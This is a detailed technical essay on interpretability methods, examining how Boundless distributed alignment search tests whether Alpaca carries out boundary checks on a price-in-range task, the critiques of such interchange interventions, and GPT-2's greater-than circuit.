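Distributed alignment search (DAS), an earlier method from the same group, learns which directions to copy. For each pair of prompts, the researchers run the model on both and record the residual-stream vectors h_b (base) and h_s (source) at one layer and one token position. They rotate both vectors with an orthogonal matrix R, take some of the rotated coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, rotate back, and let the model finish its run on the base prompt. The patched vector is

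h* = Rᵀ[(1 − M) ∘ Rh_b + M ∘ Rh_s],

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and the mask M has a 1 for each coordinate that comes from the source and a 0 for each that stays.

In the original method, the researcher has to decide in advance how many coordinates to copy. Trying every size from 1 to 4,096 at every layer and position would take far too long, so Boundless DAS learns the size as well. A variable occupies the coordinates between two boundaries b₁ and b₂, and the mask for coordinate k is

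M_k = σ((k − b₁)/β) × σ((b₂ − k)/β),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The temperature β falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. With boundaries at 0 and 400, coordinate 300 starts with a mask value of about 0.88 and coordinate 500 with about 0.12. Moving the boundary slightly then changes the output slightly, and gradient descent can work out which way to move it. By the end of training the mask is almost a clean cut, and for testing the researchers round it to zeros and ones.

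The hypothesised algorithm supplies the training labels. If a swap gives the base prompt a passing lower-bound check and the prompt already passes the upper-bound check, the label is Yes. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log of the probability that the patched model gives to the label. Training changes only the rotation and the boundaries, not Alpaca's weights. The rotation has 16.8 million entries and is trained on 20,000 pairs, so the relevant scores are those on 1,000 separate test pairs.

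In a sample of training runs, each variable that was successfully aligned occupied only 5 to 10 per cent of the space, or about 200 to 400 coordinates. The training may partly explain why these subspaces are so small. *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), a tutorial for the group's software library pyvene, adds the boundary positions to the loss, which rewards a smaller subspace, but the formula in the original paper has no such term.

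Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores an alignment by the share of test pairs on which the patched network gives the same answer as the algorithm does after the same swap. Stanford NLP's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), the project's web page, gives an arithmetic example in which the base is (2 + 3) × 4 and the source is (1 + 2) × 3. If some neurons hold the sum in brackets, copying their values from the source run into the base run should make the network answer (1 + 2) × 4 = 12, although the correct answers to the two prompts are 20 and 9.

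Wu and colleagues searched layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They also trained an alignment on the token just before the price, as a control. They trained separately for each combination of layer and position, using three random seeds, and reported the result from the best seed.

### What a lower-bound swap should do

The predicted answer depends on where each price lies relative to the bounds in its own prompt. A lower-bound swap replaces the base's value of A with the source's and leaves the base's value of B unchanged.

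| | Source below its range | Source inside | Source above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base below its range** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Base inside** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Base above** | No | No | No |

The bottom row is all No because the base has failed its upper-bound check, and no value of A can rescue it. (Its left-hand cell is the state in which both checks fail.)

The most informative cell has the base price below its range and the source price above its range, as with 0.90 and 9.50 earlier. Both prompts call for a No, but the swap should give a Yes. In Wu and colleagues' own example, the two prompts also have different bounds. The base price is 1.50, with bounds of 2.50 and 7.50, and the source price is 9.50, with bounds of 3.50 and 8.50. Later DAS studies sometimes guard against swaps that merely copy the source's answer. For example, *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026), a study of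 negation, includes "anti-copy" controls in its intervention data.

*An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms* (Wu, Du and Pimentel, 2023), another pyvene tutorial, includes the code that draws pairs for a lower-bound swap. The code makes the predicted answer Yes half the time, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%. For a Yes, it picks one of the four Yes cells in the table at random, and for a No, one of the five No cells.

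Consider a swap that has no effect, so that the base answer stays as it was. It matches the prediction in two of the four Yes cells, where the base is inside, and in four of the five No cells, all except base inside and source below. Its score is

(2/4 + 4/5)/2 = 0.65.

A swap that copies the source's answer also gets 0.65. It is right in the two Yes cells where the source is inside the range, and in every No cell except the one where the base is above the range and the source is inside it. Both figures are calculated from the printed code, not reported by the researchers. That code handles swaps from two sources at once, so the figures assume that the single-source version draws from the same cells in the same proportions.

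The same arithmetic limits the score possible under some wrong explanations. Pairs with the base below and the source above make up one-eighth of the sample, so a swap that was always wrong on them and right everywhere else would score 0.875. If Alpaca multiplied x − L by U − x and the swap replaced only x − L, Alpaca would answer Yes on the pairs in which both checks fail, where the two-check algorithm predicts No. Those pairs make up one-tenth of the sample, so the swap could score at most 0.90.

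Wu's tutorial repeats the lower-bound experiment at layer 15 and position 80 and reaches an IIA of 0.96 on 1,000 test pairs. To get that score on this mix, the model must have answered Yes on at least about two-thirds of the pairs with the base below and the source above. It must also have answered No on at least 60 per cent of the pairs in which both checks fail, which counts against the product. Each minimum assumes that the model made no mistakes on the other pairs. The researchers have published only overall scores, so the actual figure for each cell is unknown, although it would be easy to compute.

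### Scores for the four algorithms

The table gives each algorithm's highest IIA across all layers and positions, and the approximate score Wu and colleagues report when a random rotation replaces the learned one.

| Algorithm | Variable swapped | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound check, with the upper bound left to the final step | A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Both checks | A or B | 0.86 | 0.50 |
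| Distance from the midpoint | Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The pair of bounds | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca carries out the boundary checks and does not use the midpoint or a bundled bracket. The algorithms with boundary checks beat their baselines by 36 to 40 points, while the other two beat theirs by only 10 to 12.

Comparing the boundary checks with the random-rotation baseline of 0.50 may overstate their result. If a random swap of a few hundred coordinates had no effect, it would score 0.65 on the tutorial's mix of pairs, or about 0.61 if Alpaca's 15 per cent of wrong answers fell evenly across the cells. The researchers got about 0.50, which suggests that their pairs had a different mix or that the random swap disturbed the answer. I would not give the difference much weight, since 0.90 is also well above 0.65.

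The lower-bound score is also higher than Alpaca's task accuracy of 0.85. Wu and colleagues say that a swap can occasionally put the model "in a better state" than the one it reached by itself. The two figures may also come from different mixes of prompts, because task accuracy is measured on randomly drawn amounts, while the sampler for swaps chooses prices by region. In the tutorial, the IIA of 0.96 is likewise higher than the task accuracy of 0.92.

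In the algorithm with both checks, each swap changes either A or B, and the score of 0.86 combines both kinds of swap. If half of the swaps were of each kind and the lower-bound swaps again scored 0.90, the upper-bound swaps would have scored 0.82. This is only a rough estimate, because the two algorithms had separate training runs and their best scores may come from different places in the network. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score to the difficulty of aligning two variables at once.

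### Where the results of the checks appear

Both boundary-check algorithms score high mainly around layer 10 at position 75, a token or two after the price, and in the upper layers at the end of the prompt. Their scores fall sharply at positions 76 to 79, between these two areas. On the midpoint and bracket maps, every position scores somewhat above its baseline, but none scores very high.

Wu and colleagues take this to mean that Alpaca has computed the results by layer 10 at position 75 and later copies them to the final token, where it produces the answer. The gap in the middle fits this account, because an attention head at the final token can read from position 75 directly, without relying on the tokens in between. But the copying is only inferred from the map. Confirming it would require blocking the connection between the two positions and checking whether the answers get worse.

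The map is also coarse because the search covered only every fifth layer, so the comparison might be finished anywhere from layer 6 to layer 10. Nor can it show how Alpaca makes the comparison, because DAS takes a variable's value as given and looks for where the network stores it. The analysis doesn't examine the heads that bring the bounds forward or the neurons that compare the digits.

### Transfer to new bounds, prefixes and answer words

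To check whether an alignment for the lower-bound variable works only on the prompts it was trained on, Wu and colleagues trained one with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 without changing the rotation. The best IIA was 0.94 on the original bounds and 0.95 on the new ones, about equal to the task accuracy in each case.

This is a good test because the bounds were fixed during training, so the rotation could have found a subspace that only encodes whether the price is above 5.49. That subspace would have classified nearly every price inside the new interval as too low. The alignment kept working, so the variable seems to encode how the price compares with the bound in the prompt. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of intervals, both 3.00 wide.

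The other two transfer tests used the algorithm with both checks. One added a short irrelevant sentence before the instruction, drawn from twenty written by GPT-4, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." The best IIA was 0.83, compared with 0.86 without the prefix, and the map of scores over layers and positions hardly changed (its correlation with the original was 0.99). The alignment therefore doesn't depend on the absolute position of the price, since the prefix shifts every later token.

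In the other test, the instruction was to answer "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. The best IIA was again 0.83, but the correlation between the maps fell to 0.87. Leaving out the top three layers at the last token raised it to 0.92. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca combines the result with the required answer words only near the output, so the subspace can't simply encode the word "Yes" before that point.

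It could still be a more general code for an affirmative answer, which would carry over from "Yes" to "True" just as well. The pairs in which the base number is below the range and the source number is above it are evidence against this, at least for the lower-bound variable, because neither prompt has an affirmative answer to copy.

### Prompts that Alpaca gets wrong

Wu and colleagues also tested the account on 1,000 examples that Alpaca answers incorrectly, using the alignment for both checks. The best IIA was 0.71, and the map had a correlation of 0.84 with the original, compared with 0.88 and 0.99 on examples that Alpaca answers correctly.

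A score of 0.71 is surprisingly high, because on the tutorial's mix of pairs, a swap that left every wrong answer in place would match the prediction only 35 per cent of the time. So after many of these swaps, the model gave the predicted answer even though it had answered the original prompt incorrectly. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts but narrowly misses the right output.

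That may be so, but other explanations also fit the score. Alpaca might get the lower-bound check wrong and the upper-bound check right, in which case swapping in a correct value from another prompt would repair the answer. Or it might get both checks right and combine them badly. To tell these apart, one would need to know how the errors are distributed. If they are mostly on prices that share a units digit with a bound, the comparison itself is probably failing, but if they are spread evenly over all prices, the fault is probably later in the network.

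### Can the search find a variable that isn't there?

DAS has millions of free parameters, so it might make the output match the labels even in a network that can't do the task. Wu and colleagues tested this on the first layer of a Llama model with random weights, which gets almost none of the prompts right. DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 at some tokens, close to the 0.66 achieved by always giving the most frequent label.

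The search had found directions that push the network towards outputting Yes or No, but in the cases near chance these directions did not distinguish between the two. The researchers could just as easily find directions that made the random network output "dog" and "give". All of these alignments fell to an IIA of zero on the transfer tests and when the researchers moved them to another random network.

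The midpoint and bracket algorithms scored 0.70 and 0.72 in Alpaca, little better than DAS can score in a random network. The boundary checks scored well above that level and also passed the transfer tests that the random alignments failed. The comparison is rough because the random-network test covered only one layer and the baseline depends on the mix of labels.

DAS also does not always find what researchers look for in a trained network. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to search for the carry in four-digit addition in two versions of a language model. On held-out problems, the best interventions produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6 per cent of the time in one version and 12.5 per cent in the other. These figures are not comparable with Alpaca's, because a multi-digit answer is much harder to get by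 chance than a Yes or No, but they do show that the search found very little.

Another useful baseline, which needs no training, is to copy the entire state at the same layer and position. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that DAS trained with cross-entropy often changes a model's output more than copying the whole state does, and that most of the excess comes from the training objective. For the price task, a complete copy at the final token in a late layer should mostly transfer the source's answer and score about 0.65. The learned swap has to score higher than that to support the algorithm, so a higher score is not suspicious in itself. A map of whole-state copies would still show, without any training, which positions carry information about the answer, but Wu and colleagues did not report one.

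### Conflicting values at two positions

Since the lower-bound result can be swapped at more than one position, Wu, Du and Pimentel tested what happens when two positions hold opposite values. They used layer 15 and their learned alignments at positions 75 and 80. For each base prompt they drew two source prompts, one that passes the lower-bound check and one that fails it, and put one source's value at position 75 and the other's at position 80. They left out base prices above the range because the answer for those is No whatever the lower-bound result.

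They then scored the answers twice, once against each position's prediction. They concluded that the model "will trust the earlier site", position 75, but added that it is hard to say whether this would hold up in more tests. When both sources had the same lower-bound result, the double swap seemed to work well.

This fits the idea that Alpaca keeps the result at position 75 and later tokens read it from there. But it is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.96 for swaps at position 80 alone, where position 75 still holds the base's own value. In about 35 per cent of pairs on the tutorial's mix, the values at the two positions differ in a way that changes the predicted answer. Only 4 per cent of all answers were wrong, so the model must have used the value at position 80 in at least 89 per cent of those pairs.

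So the output follows position 80 when it conflicts with a natural value at position 75, but follows position 75 when the value there is swapped in. Perhaps the learned swap at position 75 affects the output more strongly than any value the model produces there itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe this kind of excess, and Grant and colleagues found that swaps in this Boundless DAS set-up produce states unlike the model's natural ones. If so, the result shows which intervention is stronger but is weak evidence about which position Alpaca normally relies on. One could check this by scaling both swaps down until each has the same effect as a natural change in the price, then repeating the test.

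The tutorial also includes two controls that are less useful than they look. An alignment trained at position 78 scored 0.64, and one trained for the bracket algorithm at position 81 scored 0.68. But the code tested both at position 75, where neither was trained. A low score there doesn't mean that the variable is missing from the position where the training took place. (The 0.64 is, however, almost exactly what a swap with no effect should score.)

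### Variables that the search left out

Nobody has reported a score for the upper-bound check alone. The lower-bound result is the best-supported variable, and a model could compute it first, then compare the price with the upper bound only as it produces the answer. The evidence for a separate upper-bound result is the pooled score of 0.86 and the transfer tests that used the same alignment. A run with B as the only variable would mirror the lower-bound run. The most informative case would have the base price above the range and the source price below it, where both prompts again call for a No and the swap should give a Yes.

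Wu and colleagues also didn't test a single variable with the three values "below", "inside" and "above". Whether the existing results rule one out depends on how the network would lay out the values. If they lay along a straight line, swapping the variable would always copy the source's position, and therefore its answer, and would score about 0.65. If the network instead put "below" at (0, 1), "inside" at (1, 1) and "above" at (1, 0), copying only the first coordinate from "above" into "below" would give (1, 1), which is "inside", as the two-check algorithm predicts. These coordinates are A and B, so in this layout one three-way variable is effectively the same as two bits.

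Other triangles would give intermediate results. If the three corners were equally spaced, the same kind of swap would land halfway between "inside" and "above", and the answer could go either way. Swapping the whole three-way variable would not settle the matter in this task, because the predicted answer is always the same as the source's answer. A prompt that asked for three different replies, such as "too low", "in range" and "too high", would help, because the model would then have to distinguish the two kinds of No.

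The negative results for the midpoint and the bracket are weaker than the scores suggest. Both variables depend only on the bounds, which come before the price, so Alpaca could compute them within the instruction and store them there for attention heads to retrieve later. The search didn't cover those tokens, because it started at the first digit of the price, plus the token just before it. That extra token is a fair control for the boundary checks, since the model hasn't processed the price yet, but not for the midpoint and the bracket, since the model has already processed both bounds and could well be storing information about them there.

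Searching the instruction would be harder than searching the price, because the two bounds take up eight tokens and each alignment covers only one. Wu and colleagues say that aligning ten tokens together would need a rotation with 1.6 billion parameters, more than they could train. Copying the full states at the eight tokens from a source with different bounds needs no rotation. The patched model should judge the base price by the source's interval at layers before the model has finished passing the bounds to later tokens. The layer at which this stops working would show when the model has finished passing them on, though not whether it had stored them together or computed a midpoint. Wu and colleagues accept that a failed search does not prove a variable is absent, and Stanford NLP lists this among the project's limitations.

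Alternatively, the subspace might hold the margin x − L rather than the bit A. Copying the margin would lead to the same predicted answer in every cell of the 3×3 table, provided the model answers Yes when the smaller of the two margins is at least zero. The smaller margin equals h − |x − m|, so such a network would compute the midpoint test without representing the midpoint, and the low score for the midpoint variable doesn't rule this out.

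Testing source prices close to the bounds could show whether the subspace holds a bit or a margin. A bit would have the same value for a price one cent above the lower bound as for a price five dollars above it, so both should work equally well as sources. If the subspace holds a margin, the price one cent above the bound should have a much weaker effect, and the patched model should give Yes a much lower probability.

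## Whether a successful swap shows how the model works

About nine times in ten, overwriting the part of Alpaca's internal state that seems to hold the lower-bound check changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. But such a swap can produce the predicted answer for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally works, and researchers disagree about how often this happens. Their experiments use other tasks, mostly completing a sentence with the right name, so the Alpaca result remains the only evidence about a two-sided check. The method is the same, though, and each objection could be tested with a control on the price task.

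### What a high score claims

IIA is based on the formal claim that the algorithm abstracts the network, so that interventions on the two have matching effects. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines this with an abstraction map, which assigns an algorithm state to each network state and must cover every algorithm state. In the strictest version, each variable in the algorithm has its own separate set of neurons.

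DAS tests a looser version, in which an invertible function called the alignment map first rewrites each layer's state in new coordinates. Each variable then has its own coordinates instead of its own neurons. The experimenter also copies in only values that some input would produce. In the Alpaca experiment, the alignment map is the learned rotation, and the model's top-scoring token represents the algorithm's answer.

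If every swap gives the predicted answer, the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network "under the set of interventions we perform", as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) put it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The claim therefore covers only the layers, positions, rotation and prompts in the experiment. With a score of 0.90, the explanation is also only approximate.

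The claim can also be true of more than one algorithm. Geiger and colleagues show that this kind of abstraction breaks down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Dropping B from the algorithm with both checks gives the one that computes only A in advance. So if Alpaca computes both A and B, both algorithms describe it correctly, but the one with both checks gives more detail. Merging values can likewise turn a stored margin x − L into the bit A. A high score is evidence against algorithms that predict different answers, but not against more detailed ones that predict the same answers.

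DAS also learns from the final answer alone, so nobody has to specify which points in the subspace mean A = 1 and which mean A = 0. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers take a low training loss as sufficient evidence that a suitable abstraction map exists. A swap could therefore produce the right answer through the wrong mechanism.

### Swaps that switch on a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a swap can work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their example has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

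h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The output always equals the input. The first unit varies with x but has an output weight of 0, so it is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0. Only the third passes x to the output. Copying the third unit's value from a source run with x = 5 into a base run with x = 1 gives unit values of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

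Suppose the experimenter instead copies along the diagonal between the first two units, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source exceeds the base by 4 in the first unit and equals it in the second, and the patch spreads this difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap succeeds perfectly, although it leaves the unit that carries the signal unchanged. It works because the patch reads the difference from the disconnected unit and writes half of it into the dormant unit, which affects the output.

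The same could happen with a lower-bound check. Suppose one direction in some layer reflects A but has no effect on later layers, while another never varies but could change the value of A that later layers read. A swap along the sum of the two directions would give those layers the source's value of A. It would produce the predicted answer in every cell of the 3×3 table, even when the base is below its range and the source is above its range. Testing with new bounds wouldn't expose the problem either, as long as the first direction still reflected A.

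MLP layers have plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activation space don't affect its output.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find an example in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seems to contribute very little.

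The researchers trained one direction to carry the signal in that MLP and another to carry it in the residual stream just after layer 8. From the MLP direction, they then removed the part that the MLP's output weights cancel, which can't affect later components. Every direction in the residual stream affects some later component, so from the second direction they removed the part that the three main name-finding heads don't read.

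| What the patch copies | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

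The middle column shows how much the score difference between the two names fell, as a percentage of the original difference. A value above 100 per cent means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

Removing the ignored part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect, while the residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect. Copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects and templates. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so that the layer could not have learned anything about the task. They saw similar results with 100-dimensional subspaces, which are closer in size to those in Alpaca.

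### The reply

Wu and colleagues, who include several of the inventors of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and think Makelov and colleagues have discovered something about how networks distribute information. They also doubt that the MLP direction has much effect. It changed only 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent of these sentences right, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. The measure in the middle column can also change a lot while the model's behaviour stays the same. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name halves but its answer doesn't change.

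Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often carry the same signal, so three with an effect this size would be enough to change the answer. I find their second example, in which answers do change, harder to dismiss. In GPT-2 XL, patching one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and this stopped working once they removed the ignored part of that direction.

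Wu and colleagues also argue that the test rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the third unit carries the signal, and the output depends only on the activations' component along (0, 2, 1). The test keeps only the part of the third unit's direction that lies along (0, 2, 1), which is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit seems to fail the test.

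But the figure of 1.8 depends on leaving that vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues patch the whole line that the vector spans, which means rescaling the vector to length 1. The hidden state then becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5 again. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should widen the gap, but here it closes the gap. The diagonal direction also gives 5 with rescaling and 2.6 without it, so neither version of the test identifies the diagonal as the misleading direction. Because only one line affects the output, the test reduces every direction to that line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

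Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are arbitrary in the small network, because rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal look like the unit that carries the signal. Their argument about GPT-2 relies on treating heads and MLP layers as natural units. One could instead say that the MLP contains two subspaces that carry the signal and normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their analysis predicts such a pair in almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate. The two sides are closer than the word "illusion" suggests. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the critique, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

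Showing that the alignment agrees with named heads and neurons would answer this objection for an interval check. Alpaca's alignments are in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely because all earlier components' contributions at a position pass through it. However, each alignment covers only one position, and later heads can read from other positions. A researcher could find the heads that carry the lower-bound result to the final token, remove the part of the subspace that those heads don't read, and measure IIA again.

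Makelov and colleagues made roughly this check for their residual-stream direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction the name-finding heads are most sensitive to was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. They also confirmed that the heads known to send the signal write to the residual-stream direction. There is no list of such heads for the price task.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

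The definition of abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, not only a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with this freedom, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every input produces a different state at every layer, so the network never loses information about the input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads to it.
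- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The proof relies on each state identifying its input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore give any variable in the algorithm its own coordinate, and set that coordinate to the value the algorithm would compute for the input. After a swap, the inverse map can turn the new combination of coordinates into a state that leads to the required answer.

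On the price task, a map like this could match Alpaca to the midpoint algorithm as easily as to the boundary checks. The theorem doesn't strictly apply because Alpaca gets about 15 per cent of prompts wrong, but the experiments suggest that flexible maps can succeed even when a network can't do the task.

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map: one that only selects neurons, a rotation (as in DAS), and a reversible neural network. For their first task, they trained a small three-layer network to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, that is, whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). It did this almost perfectly. With rotations, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted the third layer much worse than the earlier ones, but with the reversible network it fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most flexible maps also reached an IIA of over 80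 per cent on a network with random weights.

The second task, name completion, used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million or more learned the task. But when the weights were random, the flexible map achieved perfect alignment at every size.

Restricting the map to rotations restores part of the test's value, because a rotation can help to distinguish a network that has learned the task from one that hasn't. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. With a rotation, its IIA roughly followed its accuracy during training, while with an eight-layer neural map it was close to 100 per cent throughout. But the IIA with a rotation was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that the rotation may also "learn the task". They lean towards linear maps here but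 say they can't formally justify the preference.

A rotation also assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace of its own. Digits on a circle meet this assumption, because the circle lies in a plane that a rotation can isolate. But a model might represent price along a curve, with "above the lower bound" as one stretch of it. Copying the coordinates that contain the curve would then copy the price too, affecting both checks. A low score can therefore mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that no rotation can separate the variable from everything else. This is another reason not to rule out the midpoint in Alpaca.

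The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples. Even the neural map failed for one algorithm, which carries the first object forward much as the price task carries bracket identity. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent, apparently because the map was too small. More importantly, the learned map did well on ordinary held-out data but generalised poorly, with low IIA, when the training and test sentences had no names in common. A random split into training and test prompts is therefore too easy a test.

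The equivalent control for an interval check is to hold out whole brackets. The Alpaca study trained the map on one pair of bounds and tested it on another. A harder test would train on many brackets but leave out, for example, every lower bound from 3.00 to 4.99. A map that only recognises the training prompts could not rely on that recognition when tested on those bounds.

A second control applies the same type of map to a network with random weights, using the same layers and prompts. The resulting score shows how well the map can do without anything the model learned in training. For Alpaca's rotations, this score was little better than the score from always giving the most common label.

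### States the model never reaches by itself

Grant and colleagues found that a wide range of intervention methods, like Boundless DAS, produce states that no prompt would. Such a state is a reason to examine a swap more closely, but it doesn't prove that the swap is misleading, as the three-unit network shows. The network's natural states all have the form (x, 0, x). Copying the third unit produces (1, 0, 5) and copying along the diagonal produces (3, 2, 1), neither of which has that form. The first state is harmless because the mismatched unit has no effect on the output, but the second activates a dormant unit, which changes the output.

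In the price task, the state in which both checks fail is always unnatural, but many other swaps have a natural counterpart. For example, a swap might make a base price of 2.00 pass the lower-bound check when the bounds are 3.00 and 8.00. If the lower bound were 1.50 instead, the same price would pass both checks without any intervention. The state from that prompt shows roughly what the patched state should look like. The two won't match exactly, because the patched state may still contain information about the original bound of 3.00, so the test is whether later heads and neurons respond to both in the same way. If the swap activates neurons that are inactive on both prompts, it is probably using a dormant pathway. This control again requires researchers to know which heads and neurons are involved.

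Another warning sign is that copying part of a state has a larger effect than copying all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole state. If copying the whole state raises the score of Yes relative to No by 10, and copying one part raises it by 14, copying the rest must lower it by about 4. In the GPT-2 table, even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than the whole residual stream (140.7 per cent against 123.6).

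The excess arises because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the swap pushes harder towards the desired answer, even after the answer has changed. In fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced it with a loss that penalises any departure from the effect of changing the whole input. At the last state before the output, this reduced the effect of the DAS swap from far above that of changing the whole input to close to it. At most sites inside the network, DAS trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole state. At some of these sites, copying the whole state had no significant effect, and the learned swap worked mostly by changing how later heads distribute their attention.

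IIA can hide an excess like this because it depends only on which answer scores highest. On the price task, researchers could compare how much the scores of Yes and No change after a learned swap with how much they change after a whole-state copy. The comparison is fair only when both interventions should produce the same answer, as when the base price is below its range and the source price is inside its range.

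Different training may also help. Grant and colleagues adapted an existing loss to apply to the subspace being swapped, which improved results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe CDAS, a 2026 variant of DAS that trains the patched model to match all the next-token probabilities of the source run instead of making one answer as likely as possible. For a lower-bound swap, the source run would often be the wrong target, because its answer can differ from the predicted one. The natural counterpart, with the same price and a lower bound of 1.50, would be a better target.

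### How DAS compares with other methods

Some methods choose what to copy without training on the model's answers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), for instance, is a second network trained to rewrite each state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, without any information about the task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks and five models that covers both approaches. In its test of how well a method locates a given variable, DAS did best, and SAE features were no better than individual neurons.

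This is a good reason to prefer DAS when looking for a variable such as A, but it doesn't answer the objections above. Benchmarks of this kind score a method by how well its swaps produce the predicted output, which DAS is trained to do and SAEs are not. On CausalGym, an earlier benchmark of linguistic tasks, DAS scores a median of two to three times as high as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that this lead comes from the excess effect, not from finding a better region of the network.

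An SAE could still provide an independent check on DAS. Suppose one of its features was active whenever the price was at least L, across many brackets, and lay mostly within the subspace DAS found. Training on Yes and No answers could not explain that agreement, because the SAE is not trained on those labels.

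## The lower-bound comparison circuit in GPT-2

Several of the controls above need a list of the heads and neurons involved. No such list exists for Alpaca, but one exists for a one-sided check in GPT-2 small, a much smaller model with about 120 million parameters. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) worked out how the model picks an end year later than a given start year. Later studies of the task start from the circuit they found. All of this evidence is about lower bounds. GPT-2 fails on the upper-bound prompts they tried, often because it runs the lower-bound circuit instead.

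### Predicting a valid end year

A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". GPT-2 splits 1732 into the tokens "17" and "32", so the next token should be the last two digits of the end year. The end year must be later than the start year, so 32 is a strict lower bound and any value from 33 to 99 is valid.

In the price task, the prompt contains both bounds and the number to check. In the GPT-2 task, it contains only the lower bound. GPT-2 has to turn that bound into scores for every candidate end year at once, and it may never represent the number being checked. The prompt also supplies the century, so the comparison depends on a single token and the model doesn't have to handle tied leading digits.

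Hanna and colleagues generated prompts from 120 nouns for things that last, such as "war", "dynasty" and "pilgrimage", with start years from the twelfth to the eighteenth century. They left out years such as 1700, which GPT-2 reads as one token. Their main measure is the probability difference. For a start year ending in s, it is

D = Σ p(y) over y > s, minus Σ p(y) over y ≤ s,

where p(y) is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the two-digit year y. If GPT-2 put 90 per cent of its probability on 33 to 99, 6 per cent on 00 to 32 and the rest on other tokens, D would be 84 per cent. Over 10,000 prompts, it averaged 81.7 per cent, and GPT-2's top choice was always valid.

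A model that always answered 99 would get a perfect D without comparing anything. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured cutoff sharpness, p(s + 1) − p(s − 1), which for 1732 is the probability of 33 minus the probability of 31. GPT-2 averaged 6.0 per cent, a clear jump for a model that spreads its probability over many years.

The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because GPT-2 has learned how long wars and dynasties usually last. The favoured years therefore form something like an interval, but its upper end comes from training rather than the prompt.

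### Patching one path at a time

To find the components responsible, Hanna and colleagues used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves its other connections alone. This is possible because the residual stream is a sum, so each component contributes a separate term to whatever reads the stream later. To test the direct path from the MLP in layer 10 (MLP 10) to the output, for example, they would:

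1. Run GPT-2 on the normal prompt and on a corrupted copy in which the start year ends in 01, such as 1701 in place of 1732.
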